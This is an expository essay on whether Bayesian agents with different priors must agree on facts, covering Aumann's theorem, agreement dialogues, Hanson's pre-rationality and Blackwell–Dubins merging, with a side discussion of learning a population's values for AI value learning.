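# Can rational agents who start from different priors or values agree on the facts, and can a population's values be learned?

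## The two questions and the terms they need

Economists, statisticians and philosophers have long studied whether people who reason correctly but start from different beliefs can continue to disagree about facts. Choice theorists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have studied a second question, which is whether an observer could learn what the members of a population want when those wants differ between people and change over time. The two questions are connected because people act on their beliefs and wants together, so an observer who misjudges one is likely to misjudge the other.

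A wage negotiation usually involves both kinds of disagreement. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) used this example to distinguish them, in an account quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. The union's negotiator wants higher wages and the company's negotiator opposes them. They may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Stevenson called the conflict between their wishes a disagreement in attitude, in which the two attitudes cannot both be satisfied, and the conflict between their opinions a disagreement in belief, in which the two beliefs cannot both be true.

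Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude can each occur without the other. A couple who want to celebrate their anniversary on the right date, but remember different months, disagree only in belief. In another of Stevenson's examples, John accepts everything his mother believes about the dangers of football and wants to play anyway, so they disagree only in attitude. Stevenson thought the negotiators in the wage dispute might settle every factual point and still want different wages, or might agree on a wage while some of the facts remained in dispute.

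He also distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes. Suppose the union's negotiator thinks most of the workers would give up part of a pay rise for shorter hours, and the company's negotiator thinks they would not. The negotiators disagree in belief about what the workers want, so evidence bears on their dispute and one of them is wrong. The question of whether a population's values can be learned concerns beliefs of this sort.

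### Beliefs as probabilities

The mathematical work on disagreement models people as idealized reasoners called Bayesian agents, who hold probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule and choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Lin (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes two norms for such an agent's beliefs that most Bayesians accept. The first requires the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities to be non-negative and add up to 1. The second requires an agent who learns something to set the probability of every possibility the new evidence excludes to zero and scale up the others by a common factor, so that the ratios between them stay the same.

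The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking account of a given piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it assigns afterwards. These terms are relative to the evidence, so the posterior from one day's news is the prior for the next day's.

A well-known argument for the first norm appeals to betting. Someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident that it is false should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100 whether or not the claim is true. The argument assumes that people are willing to bet in line with their confidence. Lin's counterexample is a person who hates the anxiety of gambling and refuses a cheap bet on something she is nearly sure of. She refuses because of what she wants, so anyone who took her refusal for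 doubt would misread her beliefs.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 makes odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 (in everyday speech, "4 to 1"). To go back from odds of *q* to a probability, one divides *q* by 1 + *q*. The likelihood of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. Writing H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the rule is

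P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

where the vertical bar means "given". Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, call the ratio of likelihoods in the middle the Bayes factor. Posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. A factor above 1 counts in favour of the hypothesis, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of exactly 1 is no evidence either way.

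The company's negotiator gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the company can afford the rise, and the union's negotiator gives it 0.8. An auditor examines the accounts and reports that the company can pay. Both negotiators accept that such a report is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so each multiplies his odds by 4. Later a second auditor, working separately, makes the same report, which is equally reliable.

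| | Company's negotiator | Union's negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prior odds | 1/4 | 4 |
| Odds after the first report | 1 | 16 |
| Probability after the first report | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Odds after the second report | 4 | 64 |
| Probability after the second report | 0.8 | 0.98 |

After the first report, both men's probabilities have moved in the same direction but still differ, at 0.5 and about 0.94. Neither man has made a mistake. The union negotiator's odds were 16 times the company negotiator's before the report and still are after it, because both men multiplied their odds by the same number. More evidence won't change that ratio if they both read it in the same way. The gap between their probabilities does shrink, from 0.6 before the first report to 0.44 after it and 0.18 after the second, because probabilities cannot rise above 1 and the higher one has less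 room to rise.

The arithmetic depends on conditions that often fail in real disputes. If the company's negotiator thinks the auditor would have written the same report whatever the accounts showed, his Bayes factor is 1 and he stays at 0.2. The second report counts in full only if, given whether the company can pay, the first report doesn't change the probability of the second. A report by an accountant who copied the first auditor's figures adds no evidence. A negotiator who starts at exactly zero stays there, because zero times any Bayes factor is zero.

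A hypothesis can also remain improbable despite strong evidence for it. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a disease that affects 0.5% of people and a test that detects 99% of cases but also gives a positive result for 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50, but the posterior odds are still only about 1 to 4, a probability of roughly 20%. A doctor who started from a higher prior, perhaps because she had seen symptoms, would be much more confident after the same result that the patient had the disease.

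Much therefore depends on the prior, and the two norms constrain it very little. Lin gives the example of an agent who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Some priors that satisfy both norms make the agent more confident that the next raven will be black, and others make it less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept every prior that is coherent, meaning roughly that its probabilities fit together as the first norm requires. Objective Bayesians think that a rational agent must also spread its probabilities evenly over certain possibilities unless it has some reason not to. A subjective Bayesian would accept both 0.2 and 0.8 as the negotiators' starting probabilities, while an objective Bayesian would first want to know what earlier evidence had led the negotiators to them.

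### Wants as utilities

The other part of a Bayesian agent is its utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how much the agent wants it. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sizes of the utilities therefore matter as well as their order.

Suppose that the company's negotiator ultimately cares only about the company's health. He gives a utility of −10 to a rise that the company can afford, −100 to a rise that it cannot, and −30 to a refusal followed by a strike. His prior probability that the company can afford the rise is 0.2, so the expected utility of granting it is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−100) = −82, and he refuses. After the first report, the expected utility is −55 and he still refuses. After the second, it is −28, slightly better than the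 strike, so he grants the rise.

The negotiator no longer opposes the rise, though he cares about exactly what he cared about before. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants for what it leads to. The negotiator wanted low wages only for the sake of the company's health, which was his terminal value, so two auditors' reports were enough to change his mind about wages. John, by contrast, may want to play football for its own sake. If so, better information about injuries may give him a reason to stay at home, but it does not show that he was wrong to want to play.

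A value distribution is the share of a population that holds each possible set of terminal values. As a very crude example, if 60% of a firm's workers care most about pay and 40% care most about free time, those two figures are the distribution. The distribution is a fact about the workforce, so the two negotiators can each have a prior about it and update on the same survey, whatever either of them hopes to find. Even if they knew the distribution exactly, they might not be able to tell what any particular worker wants.

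### The conjecture of 2018

A 2018 internet forum discussion connected the two questions. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2018) described a proposal to have a machine learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximize it. The machine would learn the function because people who try to write one by hand are likely to make errors, and even small errors can have bad results. A commenter objected that someone with different life experiences would become a different person with different values. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for the true human utility function is "doomed".

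Another commenter disagreed, though their first version of the argument was too broad. The commenter wrote that the problem of differing experiences should not arise to the extent that human values are coherent and come from correct Bayesian reasoning, citing the economist Robin Hanson's argument that rational agents cannot simply start from different priors. The commenter admitted that this was a big assumption. Someone replied that it also treats values as facts about the world that people can have beliefs about, which is controversial. Reasoning can correct beliefs and instrumental values, but it is at least a respectable position that it cannot correct terminal values.

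The commenter then restated the case as two claims. One, which the commenter had assumed was obvious, was that correct Bayesian thinkers should be able to converge on beliefs even if their values differ. The other was openly speculative: under certain conditions an observer could infer the distribution of values that people actually have, even though individuals change. It has three premises, and they are separate claims:

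1. People act rationally, so that their choices fit their beliefs and values in a coherent way.
2. People's terminal values start out as draws from a known distribution.
3. Experience changes those values in ways that an observer can understand.

Assuming that people act rationally lets an observer treat their choices as evidence of their values, but the observer also has to know something about their beliefs. Stevenson's example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. He may think the move is strong, or he may be letting his opponent off lightly. Similarly, suppose a second company negotiator in the wage example has the same utilities as the first but a prior of 0.8. After one auditor's report, he grants the rise, at an expected utility of about −15, where the first negotiator refused it. An observer who assumed that two men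 with the same report must believe the same thing would wrongly conclude that they had different values. That inference would be sound if rational agents with the same information had to agree on the facts, so the answer to the question about facts affects the question about values.

The known distribution serves as the observer's prior. Suppose 60% of the workers care most about pay, so the odds that a randomly chosen worker does are 1.5, and these workers are four times as likely as the others to volunteer for overtime. If a worker volunteers, the odds rise to 6, a probability of about 0.86. But "known" could mean two things. The observer might know the original shares, which are already a large part of the answer, or might know only which sets of values are possible and have to estimate the shares from what people do. The comment does not specify which, and the second reading requires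 much more from the data.

A population's values can change lawfully even if no individual's change is predictable. Suppose that 60% of workers care most about pay, and that half of each group, those workers and the others, become parents over ten years. Parenthood turns one in five of the new parents who cared most about pay towards free time, and one in ten of the other new parents towards pay. Nobody's values change for any other reason. The share who care most about pay then falls from 60% to 56%, losing 6 points (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2) and gaining 2 (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1). An observer who knew these rates could work out the new distribution without being able to name one worker who had changed. If the rates themselves drifted unpredictably, the old survey would be a poor guide to the new workforce. That could happen even if every worker acted with perfect rationality, and people who choose badly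 might still change in perfectly regular ways.

The claim about beliefs is less obvious than the commenter thought. The two negotiators both reasoned correctly as Bayesians and read the same report in the same way, yet they ended up with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.94. Bringing them to agreement would take either much more evidence or a reason why at least one of them was not entitled to his prior.

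## The case that rational agents must agree on facts

The two negotiators in the wage dispute could disagree because they started from different priors. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two agents share a prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

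The result holds even if neither agent has any idea what evidence the other has seen. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across Aumann's paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result.

### Information partitions and common knowledge

Aumann's model begins with a set of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be, including what each agent knows. Each agent has an information partition, which divides the states into non-overlapping cells. The agent learns which cell contains the true state, but cannot distinguish between the states in that cell.

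Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Agent 1's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and agent 2's cells are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The agents want to know whether the true state is either 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so the answer is no, but neither agent can tell. Agent 1 knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so its posterior is 1/3. Agent 2 knows only that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its posterior is 1/2.

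Each agent already knows the other's posterior. Agent 1 knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and agent 2's posterior would be 1/2 in all three. Agent 2 cannot tell whether agent 1's cell is {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but agent 1's posterior would be 1/3 in both. Their disagreement does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because their posteriors are not common knowledge. Agent 2 thinks the state might be 4, in which case agent 1 would think it might be 5 or 6, where agent 2's posterior would be 0. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior.

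*Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* (Wei Dai, 2009) explains how to work out what is common knowledge between two agents. The method is to merge any of the agents' cells that overlap, and repeat until none do. Each merger is a further step of reasoning about what the other agent might know. Something is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the merged group that contains the true state. In the example, {1,2,3} overlaps with {1,2,3,4}, which overlaps with {4,5,6}, and so on up to {9}, so the merged group contains all nine states. Agent 1's posterior would be 0 in states 7, 8 and 9, so it is not common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is 1/3.

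### Aumann's proof

Let C be the merged group that contains the true state, and suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for an event A is q₁ and agent 2's is q₂. C consists of whole cells of agent 1's partition, because merging never splits a cell. Let these cells be I₁, I₂ and so on. Agent 1's posterior must be q₁ in every one of them, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of A given C is the average of agent 1's posteriors in these cells, weighted by the probability of each cell:

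P(A | C) = [P(I₁) × q₁ + P(I₂) × q₁ + …] / P(C) = q₁

The last step holds because the cells' probabilities add up to P(C). C also consists of whole cells of agent 2's partition, so the same calculation gives P(A | C) = q₂. The agents share a prior, so P(A | C) is the same in both calculations, and q₁ = q₂.

In the nine-state example, the two averages are also equal, at 2/9. Agent 1's posteriors are 1/3, 1/3 and 0 in three cells of equal size, and Agent 2's posterior is 1/2 in four of the nine states and 0 in the other five. The agents can disagree in state 1 only because their posteriors vary from cell to cell, and common knowledge of the posteriors would rule out that variation.

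The proof uses a set of states, a prior, two partitions and an event, but no utility function, so it doesn't depend on what either agent wants. A union negotiator and a company negotiator with a common prior and common knowledge of their posteriors would have to agree on whether the company could pay, even if one hoped it could and the other hoped it could not. Wants might still affect what people report. One reader of Wei Dai's article gave the example of a tobacco company's public relations officer who reasons by Bayes' rule but misleads everyone she meets. Her real posteriors would not be common knowledge.

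### Reaching agreement by talking

Agents can make their posteriors common knowledge by announcing them. In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two agents who have a common prior over finitely many states and take turns announcing their posteriors will agree after a finite number of announcements. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior. In the nine-state example, with state 1 true, the conversation goes as follows.

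| Speaker | Posterior announced | What the announcement rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where agent 1 would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where agent 2 would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 4, where agent 1 would have announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | Nothing further | 1 to 3 |

Agent 1 announces 1/3 both times, but the second announcement gives agent 2 new information. If agent 1's cell had been {4,5,6}, hearing agent 2 announce 1/2 would have eliminated 5 and 6 and made agent 1 certain of state 4. Agent 1 stayed at 1/3, so agent 2 can rule out state 4. Agent 2 then moves all the way from 1/2 to 1/3, rather than compromising on a number in between, because agent 1 had the more precise information.

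Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two rational agents can repeat the same pair of conflicting opinions any number of times and then agree. The agents can also both announce a probability of 1/4 several times and then both jump to 3/4. Any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation, unless someone claims to be certain and the other person does not immediately agree. Someone who reads only a transcript of a long argument therefore can't usually tell whether the people in it are irrational or have different priors, which makes the theorem hard to test against real conversations.

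Agents can agree without having used all their information. The online review *We Can't Disagree Forever*, named after the 1982 paper, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their rolls match. Whatever they roll, both estimate 1/6, so their posteriors are common knowledge from the start and announcing them reveals nothing. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether they matched.

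The review also describes two people who already agree and still learn from each other's opinions. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her 90%, Benjamin can infer that she saw heads too, possibly on the other flip, and his confidence rises to about 94%. If they then told each other which flip they had seen, they would end at 90% if it was the same flip and about 99% if not.

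In some settings, agents who reach agreement do use all their combined information. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, studied agents who each receive a private signal about which of two possibilities is true. If the signals are independent given the truth, then whenever a conversation ends in agreement, the agents have the same posterior they would have had if they had shared all their signals. The dice do not meet this condition, because given that the results match, one die's result determines the other's.

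### How much talk agreement takes

Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) found that the number of messages two rational agents need to reach agreement is not a major barrier. He had suspected that honest, rational people disagree because the conversation, though certain to end, would take too long to be useful. His agents share a prior and estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. After on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within 0.1 of each other with probability at least 0.9, they would need something like 1,000 messages. This number does not depend on how much either agent knows, and it stays of the same order if each message is only two bits long.

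The bound follows from a property of Bayesian estimates that Aaronson credits to Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will be built by 2050, and Alice replies that she puts the chance at 90%. If Alice is a Bayesian with the same prior as Bob, she would expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas most people in her position would expect him to move only a little, perhaps to 10% or 15%. Bob's next estimate will use both his own information and whatever her figure conveyed, and she cannot predict whether that better information will put his estimate above or below hers.

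Because Bob's new estimate averages out to Alice's, its mean square exceeds the mean square of hers by exactly the mean squared difference between the two. If the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the mean squared difference is at least δε². The mean square therefore rises by at least δε² with each message while the disagreement lasts. It cannot exceed 1, so the disagreement cannot last more than about 1/(δε²) messages.

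For N agents who can each speak only to certain others, Aaronson gives a bound on the number of messages on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the most steps a message needs to get from one agent to another. Computation is a bigger obstacle than the number of messages. The running time of his procedure for agents with limited computing power grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. He acknowledges that this is not practical.

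Wei Dai doubts that people could use such methods. The listener has to know exactly how the speaker's information is partitioned, and the speaker has to know that the listener knows this. One mistake can ruin every later inference. It seems much easier for people to tell each other their evidence. If they do that, they don't need Aumann's theorem to see why they should agree.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends the analysis to N agents and M objectives, without assuming a common prior. An objective is a function that gives every state a score between 0 and 1, and the agents must come within ε of each other on the expected score of each objective. In the worst case, any method of communication requires at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. This minimum doubles if the number of objectives doubles, and quadruples if the number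 of agents doubles. Nayebi concludes that building all human values into an AI system is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives. But the agents in the model all evaluate the same M functions, so they disagree about expected scores, not about what to want.

Nayebi also gives an upper bound on the number of messages, of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where D is the largest number of states for any objective. Aaronson's bound contains no such D. Here it comes from a preliminary stage in which the agents, whose partitions are common knowledge, exchange messages until a single prior can account for all their posteriors. They then adopt that prior and continue as Aaronson's agents do.

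The proof relies on the lemma that some message will soon give at least one agent new information as long as the agents disagree. This is true of agents with a common prior but doubtful for others. Suppose that two negotiators have the same information, start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for the same claim, and know this about each other. Each can predict everything the other will announce, so neither learns anything, and Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. They could agree by adopting a common prior, but they would need a reason to do so.

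### Whether open disagreement refutes the common prior

Some economists have used Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors. If people had a common prior, they could not publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, considered this perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption.

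In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman sees a serious problem with replying that people who publicly disagree are irrational. Scientists who have debated each other for decades and jurors who have sincerely discussed a long trial assess evidence about as well as humans can, so if they are not rational, it is unclear who is.

Lederman instead argues that public disagreement is possible even with a common prior. Aumann's proof makes four further assumptions about what is common knowledge:

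- which prior the agents share;
- that each agent updates by Bayes' rule;
- that an agent who knows something knows that he or she knows it;
- that the agents update only on true propositions.

The usual arguments for a common prior support at most the claim that rational agents share a prior and update it correctly. They do not show that everyone knows this, and knows that everyone knows it. Lederman constructs six examples in which agents share a prior, reason correctly and still have common knowledge that they disagree.

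A small change to the nine-state case produces an example of this kind. Suppose agent 2 would stubbornly stay at 1/2 in states 5 to 9, and agent 1 would stubbornly stay at 1/3 in states 7 to 9, although Bayes' rule requires 0 in both cases. Agent 1's posterior is now 1/3 and agent 2's is 1/2 in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge. The true state is still 1, where both agents follow Bayes' rule from the same prior, and each knows that the other does. But agent 2 thinks the state might be 4, in which case agent 1 would think it might be 5 or 6, where agent 2 is stubborn. Announcing their posteriors doesn't help, because each agent would announce the same number in every state. They will disagree forever, although neither is making a mistake.

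Even a very small doubt about the other agent's rationality can produce this disagreement, and real people have far larger doubts. The disagreements among the scientists and jurors are therefore weak evidence against common priors. For the same reason, a common prior gives little assurance that real people will come to agree.

Some of Aumann's assumptions are stronger than necessary. Samet extended the theorem to agents who can be unaware that they don't know something, and whose information therefore does not form a partition. Geanakoplos (1989) identified exactly which errors agents can make in processing information and still be unable to agree to disagree. The agents must never rule out the true state, and their errors must meet a technical condition he calls balance.

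Yang and Brandenburger's *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) replaces the common prior with a weaker condition called local consistency. The agents must assign the same probabilities when they have the same information, and may otherwise differ. They must also be certain of their own beliefs and treat anything they are certain of as part of their information.

Yang and Brandenburger show why they need this last condition with an example that has four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Alice and Bob have the same prior, which assigns probability 1 to *d*, but the true state is *b*. Alice learns that the state is *b* or *c* and becomes certain of *b*, while Bob learns that it is *a*, *b* or *c* and becomes certain of *c*. Each is now certain that they disagree, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Their common prior could not prevent this disagreement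 because it assigned probability zero to what each of them learned, and Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after such evidence.

Local consistency still requires two agents with the same information to have the same probabilities. The negotiators in the wage dispute don't satisfy it, because they still disagreed after reading the same report. None of these theorems implies that they must agree unless there is some reason why people with the same information should believe the same things.

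Morris asked why economists expect people to share prior probabilities but not utilities. In the statistician Leonard Savage's expected utility theory, both are derived separately for each person. Economists accepted that utilities are personal, but in practice were unwilling to treat probabilities the same way. The economist Faruk Gul also found the case for common priors unconvincing. Aumann replied to him in 1998, in a passage Lederman quotes, that the assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". Someone who already accepts that idea will accept common priors, but the remark gives a critic no new reason to.

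### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Robin Hanson tried to supply such a reason by asking where priors come from. If people were convinced that fleas sing, and learned that they believed this only because experimenters had altered their brains, they would have good reason to give up the belief. Hanson thinks the same applies to ordinary causes. For example, it might be irrational for someone to be more optimistic than his sister just because he happened to inherit different genes.

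The usual models treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, so an agent in them has no beliefs about how it might have come to have a different prior. Hanson therefore gives each agent a pre-prior, a set of hypothetical beliefs from before anyone had a prior. It assigns a probability to each combination of ordinary events and priors the agents might have. Agents can have different pre-priors.

He then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality. Let *q* be an agent's pre-prior and *p* the agent's prior. For every event E,

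*q*(E | the actual assignment of priors to all agents) = *p*(E)

The agent's prior must match the beliefs it would reach by starting from the pre-prior and learning who received which prior. This condition applies to every possible assignment of priors, so it also determines what the agent must think about cases where the priors were different.

Suppose a sister thinks the economy has a 0.7 probability of growing next year, and her brother, with the same information, thinks the probability is 0.4. Pre-rationality requires the following probabilities of growth in their pre-priors.

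| Assignment of priors | Sister's pre-prior | Brother's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| Sister has 0.7, brother has 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Sister has 0.4, brother has 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The sister must believe that growth would have been less likely if she and her brother had received each other's priors, while the brother must believe that it would have been more likely. Each must think that their own prior would have followed the facts and that the other's would not.

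Now suppose that the difference is genetic. Each sibling had an equal chance of inheriting their mother's gene for optimism instead of their father's gene for pessimism. Mendel's rules apply equally to both siblings, and the gene a child inherits has nothing to do with next year's economy. If the sister accepts this, her pre-prior must give growth the same probability in both rows. But this contradicts pre-rationality, which requires 0.7 in one row and 0.4 in the other. To avoid the contradiction, she must either change her prior or believe that she would have inherited pessimism if the economy had been less likely to grow.

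Hanson's general result is that if an agent thinks an event would have been equally likely had two agents' priors been swapped, then those two priors must give the event the same probability. He applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. Neither can believe that their priors were just as likely to have been swapped whatever the size of the universe. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only if a smaller one was more likely, and that the other's prior is informative only insofar as it matches his.

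Agents with different priors must therefore disagree about where those priors came from. The argument also applies to culturally acquired priors. Children might acquire different priors by copying different adults, but standard theories give little reason to think that some children are much better than others at copying the most accurate adults. If some children do extract more information from what they see and hear, Hanson counts that as a difference in information, which a common prior allows.

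Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion by tracing people's histories backwards. If two people's priors differ because they had different friends or teachers, we can go back to before that influence and treat the influence as evidence that each later updated on. Repeating this eventually leads back to their genes, and each person still has to ask why the prior they happened to be born with should be better than anyone else's.

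Pre-rationality does not determine what the shared prior should be. The siblings could agree on 0.55, the midpoint, but they would also satisfy the condition if both had 0.7 or both had 0.1.

### Objections to pre-rationality

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (Abram Demski, 2018) describes a case that Wei Dai used to object to the argument. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether to give a robot a prior of 2/3 or 1/3 that other coins will land heads. The robot then learns how it got its prior. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that the programmer's flip was connected with how the other coins would land, which is absurd. Dai took the pre-rationality condition to imply that whatever created an agent must itself have been rational.

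Hanson replied that he did not think pre-rationality depended much on whether the creator was rational. He thought it mattered more that an agent take account of how it was created. Demski takes this to mean that the robot should first learn about the coin flip and then correct its prior for that influence, which would make it pre-rational. He agrees that something is wrong with a robot that knows its prior came from a coin flip and keeps it anyway, but concedes that the robot breaks no law of probability. Pre-rationality therefore adds to the two norms that most Bayesians accept, and someone who accepts only those two can consistently reject it.

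Dai also complained that Hanson had not explained how an agent that violates the condition should correct itself. The robot could move to 1/2, but the condition does not single out that number. Hanson answered that no one can specify all at once how to become fully rational from any starting point, so researchers have to collect constraints on rationality gradually. Demski compares the missing procedure to a gap in game theory, where John Nash proposed his concept of equilibrium without explaining how players would reach one. He thinks it would be unreasonable to demand a complete procedure immediately, but that it would count against pre-rationality if no one could ever produce one.

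It is also unclear why a condition on pre-priors should matter to agents who have never had one. Demski sees two ways to understand a pre-prior. It might be something a theorist adds to a description of the agent, which the agent has no obvious reason to care about. Or it might describe what the agent really believes about how things would have been if its prior had been different. He finds the second view less objectionable, but it requires a theory of how to reason about such possibilities, which raises its own difficulties.

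A more basic objection is that justification has to stop somewhere. According to Demski, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that a flaw in the process that produced a prior is not enough reason to abandon it, since no prior results from an endless chain of unbiased steps. Hanson's argument is strongest against this objection in cases such as the siblings', where both priors came from the same process and neither sibling can point to anything in it that made one prior more likely to be accurate. The argument is weaker when people have specific reasons to think that their own priors came from a better process. They can then keep different priors and still satisfy pre-rationality, provided that they disagree about those origins.

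If the argument worked for values as well as beliefs, the siblings would also have to want the same things. Dai thought it would extend to utilities, and Hanson did not. Demski finds it reasonable for two people to average their beliefs when they learn that those beliefs differ only through genetic chance, but does not find averaging their values similarly reasonable. The brother can ask whether his prior would have been different if the economy had been different. But if he wants free time for its own sake more than he wants pay, there may be no fact that this preference is supposed to match, so learning that he inherited it by chance would not show that it was mistaken.

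This also suggests an answer to Morris's question about why probabilities should be less personal than utilities. The answer requires separating the two, which we can't always do from choices alone. Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so one can change an event's probability, adjust the utility of its outcomes to compensate, and get the same decisions. Hanson notes in his later essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that a theorist who could freely adjust utilities this way could always attribute a common prior to people, and could equally well attribute different priors. He rejects this approach because calling an event unlikely means something different from calling its outcomes unimportant.

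## The case that priors are free and shared evidence does the work

Subjective Bayesians, such as Savage and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, reject the demand for a common prior and ask only that each person's prior be coherent. Critics complained that this left science without objectivity. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, 2017) describes Savage's partial answer. He understood objectivity as agreement about the truth that comes from shared statistical evidence, and he gave conditions under which people with different priors could be almost certain of reaching that agreement.

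The wage dispute shows how his argument works. Suppose that independent auditors each report the correct answer 80% of the time, and that both negotiators know this. A report that the company can pay multiplies each man's odds by 4, and a report that it can't divides them by 4. If eight of the first ten auditors report that it can pay, both men multiply their odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. The company's negotiator goes from odds of 1/4 to 1,024 and the union's negotiator from 4 to 16,384, which are probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999. Their odds still differ by a factor of 16, but this hardly matters when both are almost certain that the company can pay. They now nearly agree, even if Hanson is right that they should have started from the same prior.

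Savage's result applies to any finite list of hypotheses that predict different long-run frequencies of the evidence. If two agents each give every hypothesis a positive probability, and both know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, then both can be certain that they will learn which hypothesis is true and will therefore agree.

### Two people and a coin

Often there are infinitely many hypotheses. For example, a coin's probability of landing heads, or its bias, could be any number between 0 and 1. De Finetti proved that someone who thinks the order of heads and tails carries no information must reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, and must have a prior over the possible biases.

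A convenient family of such priors is the Beta distributions. A person with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) who sees *h* heads in *n* tosses estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as

(*a* + *h*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

so the prior works like a record of *a* earlier heads and *b* earlier tails. Beta(1, 1) treats all biases as equally likely. Beta(20, 5) favours biases near 0.8, and counts for as much as 25 tosses.

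| Tosses | Heads | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) | Estimate from Beta(20, 5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.743 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.640 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.005 |

After ten tosses the two people still differ a good deal, because ten is few compared with 25. After a thousand, both priors are small additions to a large record. Once the record is much longer than the priors, collecting ten times as many tosses cuts the gap to about a tenth.

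The two people disagree more about some other questions. After the thousand tosses, the first gives a probability of about 0.44 that the long-run share of heads will be above 0.602, and the second gives about 0.57. They need many more tosses to settle a question this fine.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a convergence result that covers all questions about the future of a sequence at once. The result doesn't require the observations to be independent or to come from anything like a fixed bias.

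The theorem measures disagreement by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two agents give the same event. The distance is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if one agent is certain of something the other gives probability zero. For the two people with the coin, it is about 0.13 after a thousand tosses.

The theorem also requires a condition called absolute continuity. One agent's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to another's if the second agent gives positive probability to every event to which the first does. If so, and both agents observe the same growing record, the first agent must assign probability 1 to the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future shrinking to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both agents must expect this merging of opinions.

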